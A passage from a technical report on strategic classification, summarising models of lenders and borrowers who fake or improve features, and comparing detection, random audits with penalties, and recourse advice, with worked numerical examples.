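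Couto and colleagues test 8,000 starting points on an evenly spaced grid. In every case, all lenders end up harsh, all qualified borrowers adapt, and all unqualified borrowers fake without success. Every lending decision is then correct, so a bank that monitored only its accuracy would see no problem, even though every qualified borrower is adapting.

A lenient outcome can also last if enough borrowers are qualified. In this outcome all lenders are moderate, no qualified borrower adapts, and every unqualified borrower fakes successfully. A moderate lender then earns ρ·p_G − λ(1 − p_G) per applicant. A lender that switched to a harsh bar would earn nothing, because it would reject the fakers along with all the qualified people who hadn't adapted. Staying moderate is better if

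p_G > λ / (λ + ρ).

If a lender gains 10 on a good loan and loses 50 on a bad one, lending to everyone is profitable only when more than 83% of borrowers are qualified. At 85%, lenders can just afford to approve everyone and absorb the losses from fraud. But only 15% of starting points lead to this lenient outcome, and the rest still lead to the harsh one. Doubling the gain on a good loan to 20 raises the lenient outcome's share to 30%. These percentages compare how many starting points lead to each outcome. They are not the odds for a real market, which has no reason to start at a random point on a grid.

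### What happens when they can see every fake

Couto and colleagues then change a single cell of the outcome table, so that moderate lenders reject every unqualified borrower who fakes. From 96% of starting points, all lenders now end up moderate, no qualified borrower adapts, and all unqualified borrowers improve. Average payoffs in the three outcomes, with half of the borrowers qualified, show how much is at stake:

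| Outcome | Lender, per applicant | Qualified borrower | Unqualified borrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh lenders, adapting, faking | 5 | 45 | −1 |
| Moderate lenders, no adapting, faking | −20 | 50 | 49 |
| Moderate lenders, no adapting, improving | 10 | 50 | 45 |

The equation for qualified borrowers stays the same. The other two become:

dm/dt = r·ρ·m(1 − m)·[p_G·n + (1 − p_G)(1 − z)]

dz/dt = z(1 − z)·[c_I − c_F − b·m]

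The reversal starts with the lenders. A harsh bar's only advantage was that it rejected fakes, and moderate lenders now reject them too. The only additional people a harsh bar rejects are those who would have repaid, so the lenders' bracket can no longer be negative, and moderate bars spread.

Moderate lenders also give unqualified borrowers a reason to improve, because they now accept improvers and reject fakers. Improving costs 4 more than faking but wins a loan worth 50 from every moderate lender, so it is worth the extra cost once more than 8% of lenders are moderate. Harsh lenders turn away these improvers, who are good customers, so moderate bars spread faster as more people improve.

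Qualified borrowers are the last to benefit. If half of the lenders are harsh at the start, more qualified borrowers adapt at first, and they stop only when more than 90% of lenders are moderate. Someone who measured the burden soon after the detectors were introduced could conclude that the detectors had increased it.

The model's equations suggest that a market that is already harsh might not recover. When every qualified borrower adapts and every unqualified one fakes, a moderate lender with a perfect detector makes exactly the same decisions as a harsh lender without one, so it earns no more and moderate bars don't spread. As long as fewer than 8% of lenders are moderate, no borrower has a reason to change. Couto and colleagues note these resting points but set them aside because few of their starting points end there. They matter more if detectors are introduced after the market has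 settled into the harsh outcome, which is where the baseline leads.

Detectors are also free in this model. If they cost anything, a lender in the harsh market would lose money by buying one and lowering its bar, even though each of its qualified borrowers would no longer need to spend 5. To escape the harsh market, more than 8% of the market would have to make this change together, perhaps because a regulator required it or a large lender was willing to wait for borrowers to adjust.

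### Whether faster retraining helps

In the baseline, Couto and colleagues find that retraining classifiers more often, as many institutions would in response to gaming, can make widespread gaming more likely. With 85% of borrowers qualified and a gain of 20 per good loan, 30% of starting points lead to the lenient outcome full of fakes when lenders and borrowers adjust at the same speed. That share rises to 52% when lenders adjust five times as fast.

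How fast lenders adjust affects which stable outcome the market reaches first, but not which outcomes are stable. Even if every unqualified borrower fakes, moderate lenders in this example earn more than harsh ones as long as at least 44% of the qualified haven't adapted. The qualified keep adapting until more than 90% of lenders are moderate. Slow lenders are often still divided when most of the qualified have adapted, and a harsh bar then becomes more profitable. Fast lenders can reach 90% moderate before that happens. Qualified borrowers then stop adapting, and any lender that turned harsh would lose them.

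The lenders would have been better off waiting, because they earn 17 per applicant in the harsh outcome and 9.5 in the lenient one. Borrowers of both kinds do better in the lenient outcome, so the result should concern lenders more than applicants.

Fast updating looks more favourable in an earlier model, from *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021), in which a single institution faces people who learn gradually. If the institution updates more slowly than people do, they respond to its rule, as in the standard model. If it updates much faster, they have to anticipate how it will respond to them. Ride-sharing drivers have done this by logging off together so that the pricing algorithm raises fares. In two standard prediction problems, Zrnic and colleagues prove that neither side is worse off when the institution updates faster, and sometimes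 both are better off.

In their linear regression example, the institution and the people it scores can both gain. Suppose a feature's correct weight is 1, and people can inflate the feature by up to 2. If the institution commits to a rule first, the best weight is 1/5. People inflate by the full 2 and raise their predicted score by 0.4. If the institution instead refits after people inflate the feature by a, it sets the weight to 1/(1 + a²). People gain a/(1 + a²), which is highest when a is 1, so they inflate by only 1 and gain 0.5. The institution's loss from manipulation falls from 0.4 to 0.25.

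People in this example hold back because, as a group, they foresee that inflating the feature more would make the institution trust it less. An individual borrower has no such reason to hold back, since one false payslip won't change a bank's formula. Borrowers in the population model adopt whatever benefits them at the moment, and nothing restrains them. Couto and colleagues suggest another explanation, that their model has many lenders instead of one.

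The two results also apply to different mixes of applicants. In one set of simulations by Zrnic and colleagues, both sides gained from fast updating when 10% or 50% of people were qualified, but the gain disappeared at 90%. The lenient outcome that traps fast lenders exists only when most borrowers are qualified. The population model seems closer to reality for ordinary loan applicants, who apply rarely and don't coordinate, but neither paper tests its prediction on real institutions.

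### Which assumptions carry the result

The baseline assumes that a harsh bar stops every fake, but it wouldn't stop forged payslips. If fakes could clear the High bar too, harsh lenders would suffer the same fraud as moderate ones and also lose good customers. All lenders would then become moderate, and with half the borrowers qualified, they would lose 20 per applicant. Detection would be more valuable in that market, because without it lenders would probably stop lending. But it would no longer help by lowering harsh bars, since there would be none.

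Harsh lenders' refusal to accept people who have improved also makes the baseline worse. In other models, a high bar can encourage improvement. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, a firm that expects gaming sets a higher threshold. When improvement is not too difficult, this leads more people to improve, because unqualified people can no longer be accepted any other way. Couto and colleagues examine this possibility in a separate scenario in which harsh lenders offer recourse. Perfect detection is therefore not the only change that could produce improvement, but it is the only one they test that removes the burden on qualified people from nearly every starting point.

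The model has only two types of borrower, and everyone of the same type faces the same costs. Improvement costs 5 and a loan is worth 50, so improving is realistic for every unqualified borrower. Real applicants vary in how far they are from qualifying, and for someone who would need to double their income, a perfect detector removes the option of faking without making improvement realistic. Unqualified borrowers in the model also cannot do nothing. Couto and colleagues argue that allowing this would not change their conclusions, and the baseline payoffs support them. Faking has a higher payoff than doing nothing whenever more than 2% of lenders are moderate, so the threat of fakes would keep nearly all lenders harsh even if nobody was faking.

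Moderate lenders catch either no fakes or all of them, and Couto and colleagues call their assumption of perfect detection very strong. (This report covers catch rates in between later.) A separate model gives some reason to think the bar can come down without perfect detection. In *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes*, Xie, Zuo and colleagues (2024) study one institution that catches fakes with some probability and applicants whose attempts to improve can fail. Their main example is an exam for which a student can study or hire an impostor, who charges about the same whatever the score.

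Xie and colleagues prove that if the chance of catching a fake and the chance that improvement succeeds add up to at least 1, a lower bar always means less faking. They also prove that once detection is good enough, an institution that puts more weight on preventing manipulation should lower its bar. How good detection must be depends on how scores are distributed, and below that level the institution may need to raise or lower the bar.

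They also ran simulations based on American credit scores, with a 50% chance of catching a fake and a 30% chance that improvement succeeds. They compared a lender that maximised its returns with one that gave 50% more weight to successful improvement and so set a lower bar. Under the second lender, the chance that an unqualified applicant would fake fell from 21% to 14% among white borrowers and from 28% to about 16% among Black borrowers, and the lender's returns were only slightly lower. The scores are real, but the researchers assumed the costs of faking and improving and both probabilities.

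Couto and colleagues' perfect detector also identifies whether a borrower will repay, which no document check could do. It does not test whether the application is true. In their full outcome table, which they simplify for the main analysis, moderate lenders with the detector still accept qualified borrowers who fake. A check for false documents would catch these borrowers too. Once every lender is moderate, qualified people have no reason to fake, so this difference matters mainly during the transition, when some may be inflating their figures to satisfy harsh lenders.

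The detector also never flags a truthful borrower. If it did, and moderate lenders rejected a share f of truthful applicants as a result, a qualified borrower would get 50(1 − f) on average in the moderate outcome, compared with 45 in the harsh one, where they pay 5 and are sure of a loan. At a false-flag rate of 5%, they would get 47.5 and still be better off with moderate lenders. Above 10%, they would be better off with harsh lenders and no detector, even before counting any penalty or stigma from a flag. The adapting share would still fall from 100% to zero, so the detector would look like a complete success by that measure.

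## The case for random audits backed by penalties

Couto and colleagues' moderate lenders catch every fake, which no real detector can do. Supporters of random audits argue that an institution doesn't need to catch even most fakes. Someone thinking of faking considers both the chance of getting caught and the penalty, so a severe penalty can make up for a low chance.

Economists worked out this idea long before anyone applied it to classifiers. Gary Becker's 1968 article on crime and punishment assumed that offenders weigh the potential gain against the probability and severity of punishment. If the police catch half as many offenders and the courts double the fine, the expected fine stays the same and policing costs less. Robert Townsend's 1979 paper on "costly state verification" studied lenders who must pay to find out how well a borrower's business has done. Under the best contract, the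 borrower owes a fixed sum, and the lender checks only when the borrower reports being unable to pay it.

Even a low chance of being caught can deter gaming if the penalty is large compared with the gain. In Virginia, for example, a toll evader who is caught has to pay the toll plus a fee of up to $100, according to *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026). At the full fee, evading a $5 toll costs a driver $105 if caught and nothing otherwise, so evasion stops saving money on average once the state catches about 5% of evaders.

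### Auditing suspicious claims at the same rate

*Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) applies this reasoning to social services. An agency scores applicants on features it already knows, such as welfare payments in government records, and on self-reported ones, such as a history of drug use. It accepts everyone who scores above a published threshold. Applicants lose nothing by lying unless they are audited. The agency can audit up to B applicants, and an audit always reveals whether a report is true. A liar who is audited loses the place and pays a fine c, on a scale where acceptance is worth 1.

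Suppose the agency audits a false claim with probability q. The liar gets 1 with probability 1 − q and loses c with probability q, so the average gain from lying is

(1 − q) − cq = 1 − (1 + c)q.

With an audit rate of 25% and a fine of 3, the gain is 1 − 4 × 0.25 = 0. An unqualified applicant who tells the truth also gets 0, so lying no longer pays. The rate needed is 1/(1 + c):

| Fine, relative to the value of acceptance | Audit rate at which lying stops paying |
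|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 9 | 10% |

The agency shouldn't audit accepted applicants who would qualify whatever they reported, given what the records already show, because auditing them achieves nothing. A few reports may be impossible given the records, and the agency should audit those every time. Estornell and colleagues call the remaining accepted reports "suspicious", but the term doesn't imply any sign of dishonesty, since it covers the report of every honest applicant whose acceptance depends on their own account.

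They prove that auditing all suspicious reports at the same rate minimizes the most anyone could gain by lying when everyone else is truthful. Suppose the fine is 3, and equal numbers of applicants qualify by reporting an illness or an eviction. If the agency audits 35% of illness claims and 15% of eviction claims, a false illness claim loses 0.4 on average and a false eviction claim gains 0.4, so liars will claim an eviction. If it audits 25% of both, neither lie gains anything on average. The agency can set these rates without guessing who is lying.

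With a fixed number of audits, the chance that a suspicious report is audited depends on how many there are, which applicants don't know in advance. Suppose there are three applicants and one audit, and each of the other two applicants has an even chance of truthfully filing a suspicious report. A liar's report is then the only suspicious one with probability 1/4, one of two with probability 1/2, and one of three with probability 1/4. The liar's chance of being audited is 1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/3, or about 58%, and a fine of 0.71 is enough to deter the lie. When more people truly qualify on self-reported grounds, each liar is less likely to be audited.

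Finding the suspicious reports can be computationally hard. For each report, the agency has to determine whether anyone with the same records could have true answers that fall below the bar, which is NP-hard in general when there are many questions and a complicated scoring rule. If the agency can check this quickly for each report, it can also compute the whole policy quickly.

### Why scarce places are harder to protect

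An agency with a fixed threshold can accept everyone who meets it, but a university with 20 places has to choose the top 20. Whether lying gets an applicant a place therefore depends on everyone else's reports, and when an audit exposes a liar, the place goes to somebody else. Some false claims would so rarely earn a place that auditing them wastes effort. Estornell and colleagues prove that deciding which applicants to audit is NP-hard in this setting, even with four applicants and even when the university can instantly recognize reports that must be true.

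Auditing each winner at the same rate is still a reasonable policy. With a fine of 3 and five audits for 20 places, each winner has a 25% chance of being audited, which removes any gain from lying. With three audits the chance is 15%, and a liar who is sure of a place gains 0.4. Estornell and colleagues prove that in such a case the largest gain from lying is at most 0.4 higher than under the best possible policy.

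The university could also change how it awards places. In *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017) study a single prize whose winner faces a limited penalty for a false claim. With many applicants, the best mechanism shortlists everyone above a threshold and some of those below it, then draws the winner at random from the shortlist. People with weak claims have some chance of winning without lying, which presumably makes lying less tempting.

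### When everyone might lie at once

Estornell and colleagues ask whether one person would gain by lying while everyone else is honest. Suppose 400 of 1,000 applicants are qualified, the fine is 3 and the agency can carry out 100 audits. If everyone is honest, the agency audits a quarter of the 400 accepted claims, and lying doesn't pay. But if the other 600 also claim to qualify, it can audit only 10% of the claims, and each liar gains 0.6 on average. Both universal honesty and mass lying can therefore be stable.

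Das and colleagues plan for the worst of these outcomes. Their results imply that the agency in this example needs capacity for slightly more than 250 audits, a quarter of all applicants, to rule out mass lying. If it commits to auditing more when claims rise, and people believe it, it only has to carry out about 100 audits once everyone reports truthfully.

An agency should also set its audit rate above the point where lying stops paying, not exactly at it. In one of their examples, half of the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2. The penalty for falsely claiming the larger payment is 4, and an audit costs the agency 1. If the audit rate is q, someone entitled to 1 expects 2 − 4q from lying, which equals the 1 they would get by telling the truth when q is 25%. At exactly 25% these applicants don't care whether they lie, and if all of them do, the agency's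 payoff is 0.25. Just above 25% nobody lies, and its payoff is close to 1.875. The fines and audit rates in the table above are therefore minimums to exceed.

Das and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for cases where applicants can claim several levels of payment. It finds audit rates as close to the best as the agency wants. The best policy sometimes tolerates lying. If nearly everyone truly belongs in the top category, for example, paying the few who falsely claim it can cost less than auditing so many honest people.

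They also prove that a larger penalty never hurts the agency or overall welfare, because doubling it lets the agency halve its audits without changing what applicants do. The proof assumes that audits never err. If honest applicants sometimes failed an audit, they would pay the larger penalty too.

### An audit rate for each feature

Faking one feature may be easier than faking another, and a lender can check them separately, so Ebrahimi and Franceschetti give each fakeable feature j its own detection probability, pⱼ. This is the share of claims the lender checks multiplied by the share of fakes the check catches. If audits are error-free, it equals the audit rate. A weak detector can be enough if the lender uses it widely. Checking every claim with a detector that catches one fake in five deters as much as auditing 20% of claims without error.

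Two quantities determine whether a given probability is enough. The stakes when caught, Δ, are the difference in an applicant's utility between being accepted and being caught faking. The gain from faking, D, is what an applicant saves by faking instead of taking the best honest option, before any risk of getting caught. Faking on feature j doesn't pay if

pⱼΔ ≥ Dⱼ.

Estornell and colleagues' formula is a special case. In their model, faking takes no effort or money and liars have no honest way to be accepted, so D is 1 and Δ is 1 + c.

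Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's main example adds two features to the income case in the first section. An applicant is one point below the acceptance threshold. They can earn more income (at a cost of 0.8), earn a credential (0.6), fake income (0.3) or fake a report of their assets (0.2). Acceptance is worth 1, rejection 0 and getting caught −1, so Δ is 2. The total expected cost of a fake is its initial cost plus pΔ.

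| Way to gain the point | Price with no audits | At 5% | At 20% | At 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earn more income | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Earn the credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fake income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Fake assets | 0.2 | **0.3** | 0.6 | 1.0 |

At an audit rate of 5%, the applicant fakes the asset report, because doing so costs 0.3 with the expected penalty included, half the price of the credential. At 40%, both fakes cost more than the credential, so the applicant earns it. A lower rate is enough to cause this switch. Before penalties, faking assets saves 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and the expected penalty, 2p, cancels that saving when the audit rate p reaches 20%. Faking income saves 0.3, which the penalty cancels at 15%. The lender has to audit both, because if it audits assets at 20% but income at only 5%, the applicant fakes income for 0.4.

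The same applicant could therefore fake when applying to one institution and improve when applying to another, even with the same rule and the same costs. More improvement among the second institution's applicants would not necessarily mean that it attracts more honest people.

Some applicants have no honest option that they can afford. If both the credential and the extra income cost more than acceptance is worth, faking assets gains the applicant 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the lender needs a rate of 40% to stop it. At that rate the applicant gives up instead of improving. (A subsidy that brought the credential within reach would lower the rate needed.)

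Detection in this model depends on which feature someone fakes, not on how far they inflate it. This fits a forged payslip better than Barsotti and colleagues' assumption that bigger lies are easier to catch. If size matters, though, applicants can gain by splitting a fake across several features. The model also assumes that the lender commits to its audit rates and that applicants know them. If people believe the rate is 10%, a true rate of 20% deters no more than 10% would. Once nobody fakes, the lender will be tempted to save money by auditing less. Published audit criteria and mandatory exam supervision are harder to abandon quietly.

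### Where to spend audits, and when to stop

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that the lender should choose which feature to audit by how many fakers the next increase in the rate would deter, and how much it matters to deter them, rather than by which feature offers the largest gain from faking. Suppose 300 people might fake income, with gains spread evenly between 0 and 0.3, and 200 might fake assets, with gains spread evenly between 0 and 0.8. If Δ is 2, each extra percentage point of auditing deters everyone whose gain lies in the next interval of 0.02, which is 20 people for income and 5 for assets. If checks cost the same for both, the lender should audit income first, even though asset fakers have more to gain. Auditing income at a rate of 15% deters all the income fakers, so any further audits should go to assets.

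In real populations, each increase in the audit rate may deter gradually fewer additional people. The lender should then divide its audit spending so that the last dollar spent on each feature has the same effect. This assumes that people don't switch to faking another feature when the one they prefer to fake becomes too risky.

Some faking should usually remain, because people differ in what they lose when caught. Someone with a professional licence may lose a career, while someone with no savings may never pay the fine. Suppose 100 people each gain 0.4 from faking, and their stakes Δ are spread evenly between 1 and 5. A single audit rate p deters those for whom Δ is at least 0.4/p:

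| Audit rate | Stakes needed to deter someone | Deterred | Still faking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 25 | 75 |
| 20% | 2 | 75 | 25 |
| 40% | 1 | 100 | 0 |

Raising the audit rate from 10% to 20% deters 50 more people from faking, but doubling it again deters only 25 more. If each percentage point costs the lender as much as 2.5 fakers do, the best rate is 20%. The lender then accepts that the 25 people with the least to lose will still fake, and it catches about five of them. An outsider who found these fakes could wrongly conclude that the audits had failed.

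The calculation counts only the fakers whom the lender deters. If catching a faker is as good for the lender as deterring one, the best audit rate can be higher, because more auditing also catches some of the people it doesn't deter, or lower, because deterring a person is worth less if the lender might have caught them anyway.

Lenders would also have to learn these gains, but they can't observe who was deterred from faking. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti study a lender that knows nothing at first and tries different rates on T successive applicants. With one feature, its total loss from imperfect rates grows like √T when gains are smoothly spread and thin out towards the top, and like T^(2/3) in the worst case, when they bunch at a few values. The average loss per applicant shrinks as T grows in both cases, but a lender that handles few applications may never get close to the best rate.

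### Bringing a fakeable feature back into the rule

The second section argues for a stricter rule that gives little weight to a feature that is easy to fake, however well it predicts repayment. Estornell and colleagues prove a stronger result for an agency that does no audits. If applicants lose nothing by lying and the scoring rule uses no randomness, the agency can guarantee truthful reports only by ignoring self-reported features altogether. This hurts honest applicants whose true answers would have helped them.

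With audits, the lender can choose the feature's weight and its audit rate together. In the example above, assets have a weight of 1, and faking the missing point costs 0.2. Doubling the weight makes each faked dollar count for twice as much, so faking the point costs only 0.1. This raises the gain from faking from 0.4 to 0.5 and the audit rate needed from 20% to 25%. Halving the original weight cuts the rate to 10%. A rate of 30% is enough for this applicant at any weight, because faking can't save more than the 0.6 that the credential costs.

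Audits help most when a feature predicts well, is easy to fake and has a maximum value. Suppose 40 of 100 applicants are qualified and all have the highest value of a feature, while the other 60 have the lowest. Faking the highest value costs 0.5, and acceptance is worth 1. A bank gains 1 from each loan to a qualified applicant and loses 1 on each loan to an unqualified one. Without audits, everyone presents the highest value, so the bank does best to lend to nobody. Braverman and Garg's lottery, which accepts applicants with the highest value half of the time, earns the bank 20 on average. If error-free audits stop the faking, the bank can lend to all 40 qualified applicants and earn 40, minus the cost of the audits.

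Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that the benefit of audits cannot exceed the value of the information in the fakeable features. Auditing a feature may not be worthwhile if the feature predicts little, or if it has no upper limit and a higher threshold would already separate the two groups.

### When fakers have several routes

The applicant who switched from faking assets to faking income shows why allocating audits can become difficult. Deterring someone requires closing every route they could profitably use, and different people have different routes. Suppose a lender closes a feature by auditing it at 50% and can afford to close three. Four equally large groups of fakers can each use two features:

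- income or assets
- income or rent
- assets or rent
- rent or references

Closing income, assets and rent deters three of the groups, while closing income, assets and references deters only one, because the others can switch to gaming rent. With four features, the lender can try every combination, but there are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 features out of 40.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that the general problem is NP-hard by showing that it contains a known hard problem called Densest k-Subgraph. If each feature is a dot and each group is a line between the two dots it can use, the lender has to choose k dots with as many lines as possible between them.

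How hard it is to find the best audit rates depends on whether the number of audits is capped. If the lender can buy as many audits as it likes at a fixed price each, an efficient method finds the best rates exactly. Auditing income is worth more if the lender also audits assets, since deterring people requires closing both routes, and fast methods exist for problems with this kind of reinforcement. Under a cap, the problem no longer has this structure, because each audit of one feature leaves one fewer for the others. A lender with a fixed team of inspectors faces a cap, but it can still find the best rates exactly if it audits only a few features.

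A lender might settle for a nearly optimal allocation. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti derived two limits on how close to optimal a fast method can get. One of them assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, grows exponentially with the number of variables n. AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, a month after Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's paper appeared, so that limit is no longer supported. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any such exponential, with a proof formalized in the proof checker Lean.

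The hypothesis was used to prove that, with m features, no fast method can always get within a factor of m^(1/(log log m)^c) of the best allocation, for some constant c. The hypothesis is now known to be false, so the proof fails, though the result may still be true.

The other limit still holds. No fast method can get arbitrarily close to the best allocation unless randomized algorithms can solve every NP problem in "subexponential" time, which here means about 2^(n^ε) for every positive ε. People also call the new algorithms subexponential, but Anthropic proves only a running time of 2^o(n), which would include much slower running times such as 2^(n/log n). Finding the best allocation is still NP-hard, since that result never depended on the hypothesis, and the efficient methods for a few features or a fixed price per audit still work.

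The refutation doesn't give lenders a new way to allocate audits either. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every possibility on any input that would fit in a computer's memory.

### Checking bigger claims more often

Equal audit rates make sense when every successful lie earns the same reward, but when a bigger claim earns a bigger reward, the audit rate should rise with the claim. In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) consider students who take an exam at home and report their own scores between 0 and 1. The teacher can have some of them retake it under supervision. Honesty must be each student's best choice whatever the others do, and an honest student must never get less than their true score.

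The best mechanisms set a floor γ and a maximum penalty ξ. Anyone who claims γ or less gets γ without a check. A student who claims a higher score t faces a check with probability

(t − γ) / (t + ξ).

Honest students get the grade they claim, t, and students who fail the check get −ξ. If students who claim nothing get 0.6 and those who fail the check lose only the grade (ξ = 0), the teacher checks 25% of students who claim 0.8 and 40% of those who claim 1. A liar then expects 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 from claiming 0.8 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 from claiming 1, the same as from claiming nothing. If the penalty can reach 1, the rates fall to 11% and 20%.

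Audits can deter lying without harsh penalties if the institution is willing to be generous to those at the bottom. Using the distribution of scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, Meir and colleagues calculate that a teacher could check 20% of students, punish liars only by withholding the grade, and still inflate the average grade by less than 5%. Honesty is the students' best choice even if the teacher doesn't know the distribution, which is needed only to predict how many checks it will take.

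The mechanism fails if checks are noisy. An honest student may score below their claim on a bad day, and the teacher can't tell this from a lie. Meir and colleagues therefore replace the fixed penalty with a grade that depends on the student's score in the check. In the simplest version, the teacher checks each student with a probability equal to their claim. Unchecked students get their claim plus 0.25, and checked students get twice their new score minus 0.75. A student whose true average is 0.5 gets 0.5 on average by claiming 0.5, but only 0.25 by claiming 1. Honesty is the better choice on average, but an honest student who is checked and scores 0.3 gets −0.15.

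On the SAT data, exact checks with no penalty beyond losing the grade did better than noisy checks with a large penalty. A larger penalty can make up for missed fakes much more easily than it can make up for honest people failing the check.

### When the institution doesn't want to stop every fake

Qualified people fake too, but all of these models treat a fake as something to deter. Cezar, Raghunathan and Sarkar (2020), in *Adversarial Classification*, study a firm whose good-risk and bad-risk applicants have different costs of faking. The firm loses when faking becomes cheaper for bad risks but gains when it becomes cheaper for good risks. Checking applicants can help the firm, but checking all of them may not be its best policy, even when checks are free.

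A likely reason is that good-risk borrowers sometimes look bad on paper and lie to get accepted. As with the nervous borrower in the first section, exposing them costs the bank a good loan. Bad-risk borrowers tell the same lies, so a bank that audits only some claims lets some of both kinds through. How many it should let through depends on which kind finds lying easier. If forged payslips become cheap for everyone, the bank loses on the bad risks and gains on the good ones, so the best audit rate could rise or fall.

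## The case for helping rejected applicants to improve

Audits make faking less attractive, but they don't help an unqualified applicant become qualified. Supporters of recourse argue that institutions that can't reliably detect faking should make honest improvement easier and more rewarding, so that fewer people want to fake.

Suppose a bank rejects a borrower who owes $9,000 on a credit card and $6,000 on a car. It then tells them that it would approve the loan if they cut the card debt to $4,000. If they do, they get the loan and are also more likely to repay it. Researchers usually define the best advice as the cheapest real change that would get the person accepted:

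x_R = argmin { c_R(x, x′) : f(x′) = 1, x′ ∈ A(x) }

Here c_R is the cost of really making the change, and A(x) is the set of changes this person can make, which excludes impossible ones such as becoming younger.

The easiest way for applicants to get accepted may not make them more likely to repay. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala and Gupta, 2026) gives the example of advising applicants to open dummy credit card accounts to raise their credit scores. Borrowers who follow such advice make the bank's predictions less accurate, and the advice stops working when the bank retrains its classifier. In the paper's model, advice based on what causes repayment reduces the impact of gaming, but the bank has to know those causes.

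Good advice can also fail when places are limited. Suppose a fellowship has 20 places, last year's cutoff score was 80, and it advises 30 rejected applicants to reach 80. If they all do, and the 20 accepted applicants apply again, 50 people will compete for 20 places. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) proposes jointly choosing whom to advise and what score to recommend, allowing for the rise in the cutoff as applicants improve. In experiments, personal targets could make the advice more reliable than a common target, but they required more effort from the people following it.

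### Recourse in a market of lenders

Couto and colleagues add recourse to their model of lenders and borrowers who adapt to one another. Moderate lenders again cannot detect fakes. Harsh lenders now tell rejected borrowers how to succeed, and accept unqualified borrowers who truly improve. With m, n and z again standing for the shares of moderate lenders, qualified borrowers who don't adapt, and unqualified borrowers who fake, the equation for qualified borrowers stays the same and the other two become:

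dm/dt = r·m(1 − m)·[ρ·p_G·n − λ(1 − p_G)·z]

dz/dt = z(1 − z)·[c_I − c_F − b(1 − m)]

If each population starts evenly split, the share of harsh lenders rises from 50% to about 65% and stays there. Every unqualified borrower improves, which never happened in the baseline, but every qualified borrower still pays to exceed the standard.

Once all borrowers have adapted or improved, both kinds of lender accept everyone and earn the same, so the harsh lenders have no reason to become more lenient. Any mix with more than 10% harsh lenders can therefore last, and most starting points lead to such a mix.

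Starting with many moderate lenders and improvers can produce a cycle instead. One such start has 85% moderate lenders, 10% of unqualified borrowers faking and half of the qualified not adapting. The qualified soon stop adapting altogether, while the other two groups go round in four steps:

1. When more than 92% of lenders are moderate, a faker is so unlikely to meet a harsh one that saving 4 is worth the risk. Faking spreads.
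2. Once more than 20% of unqualified borrowers fake, moderate lenders lose more to them than they gain from qualified borrowers who haven't adapted. Harsh bars spread.
3. Once more than 8% of lenders are harsh, the risk of losing a loan worth 50 outweighs the saving. Unqualified borrowers go back to improving.
4. Once faking falls below 20%, harsh lenders are mostly turning away good customers. Moderate bars spread again.

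The cycle requires p_G < λ/(λ + ρ), which with the usual numbers means that fewer than 83% of borrowers are qualified. Lenders turn harsh when the share of fakers reaches ρ·p_G / (λ(1 − p_G)), which is 20% when half of borrowers are qualified and 80% when four-fifths are. Above 83% qualified, this threshold would exceed 100%, so lenders never turn harsh, and the lenient outcome with widespread faking can last, as in the baseline.

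Couto and colleagues consider the cycle better than the settled mix, because no qualified borrower adapts. The payoffs suggest a smaller advantage. At the centre of the cycle, which is close to its long-run average, they are:

| Outcome, with half of borrowers qualified | Lender, per applicant | Qualified borrower | Unqualified borrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh lenders, no recourse | 5 | 45 | −1 |
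| Recourse, settled mix | 10 | 45 | 45 |
| Recourse, centre of the cycle | 4 | 46 | 45 |
| Perfect detection | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Qualified borrowers gain only 1 from the cycle, because the 8% of lenders who are harsh reject them for not adapting. The adapting share is zero and doesn't reflect these rejections. Lenders earn less than they did when bars were harsh and there was no recourse. Recourse mainly benefits unqualified borrowers, and qualified borrowers gain far less from it than from perfect detection.

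The scenario of Couto and colleagues also assumes that harsh lenders can still spot people who pretend to have followed the advice. If lenders couldn't, all unqualified borrowers would fake, as in the baseline, so recourse in this model adds to detection but cannot replace it.

### Audits that steer people towards improvement

Estornell, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification*, study a bank that gives advice and uses audits to find out who really followed it. The classifier is fixed and public, and audits never err. A liar whom the bank catches loses the loan and pays a fine C. If a loan is worth 1 and the bank audits a share q of accepted applications, a rejected borrower prefers improving to lying when

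c_R ≤ q(1 + C).

Auditing all accepted applications at the same rate is again best, whether the bank wants to maximize profit or the number of people who choose improvement over lying. The bank doesn't need to know what improvement costs.

More auditing can at first increase the fines people pay. In this invented example, 100 rejected borrowers have improvement costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the fine is 1:

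| Audit rate | Improve | Lie | Total fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 80 | 8 |
| 25% | 50 | 50 | 12.5 |
| 40% | 80 | 20 | 8 |
| 50% | 100 | 0 | 0 |

At 25%, the bank catches many liars but still leaves half the borrowers with a reason to lie. Estornell and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they simulated applicants using four real datasets, including one of Lending Club loans.

They also prove that applicants are worse off on average as audits or fines increase. Some of that loss falls on people who would otherwise have lied successfully, so it isn't necessarily a reason to audit less.

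### When to spend audit money on subsidies

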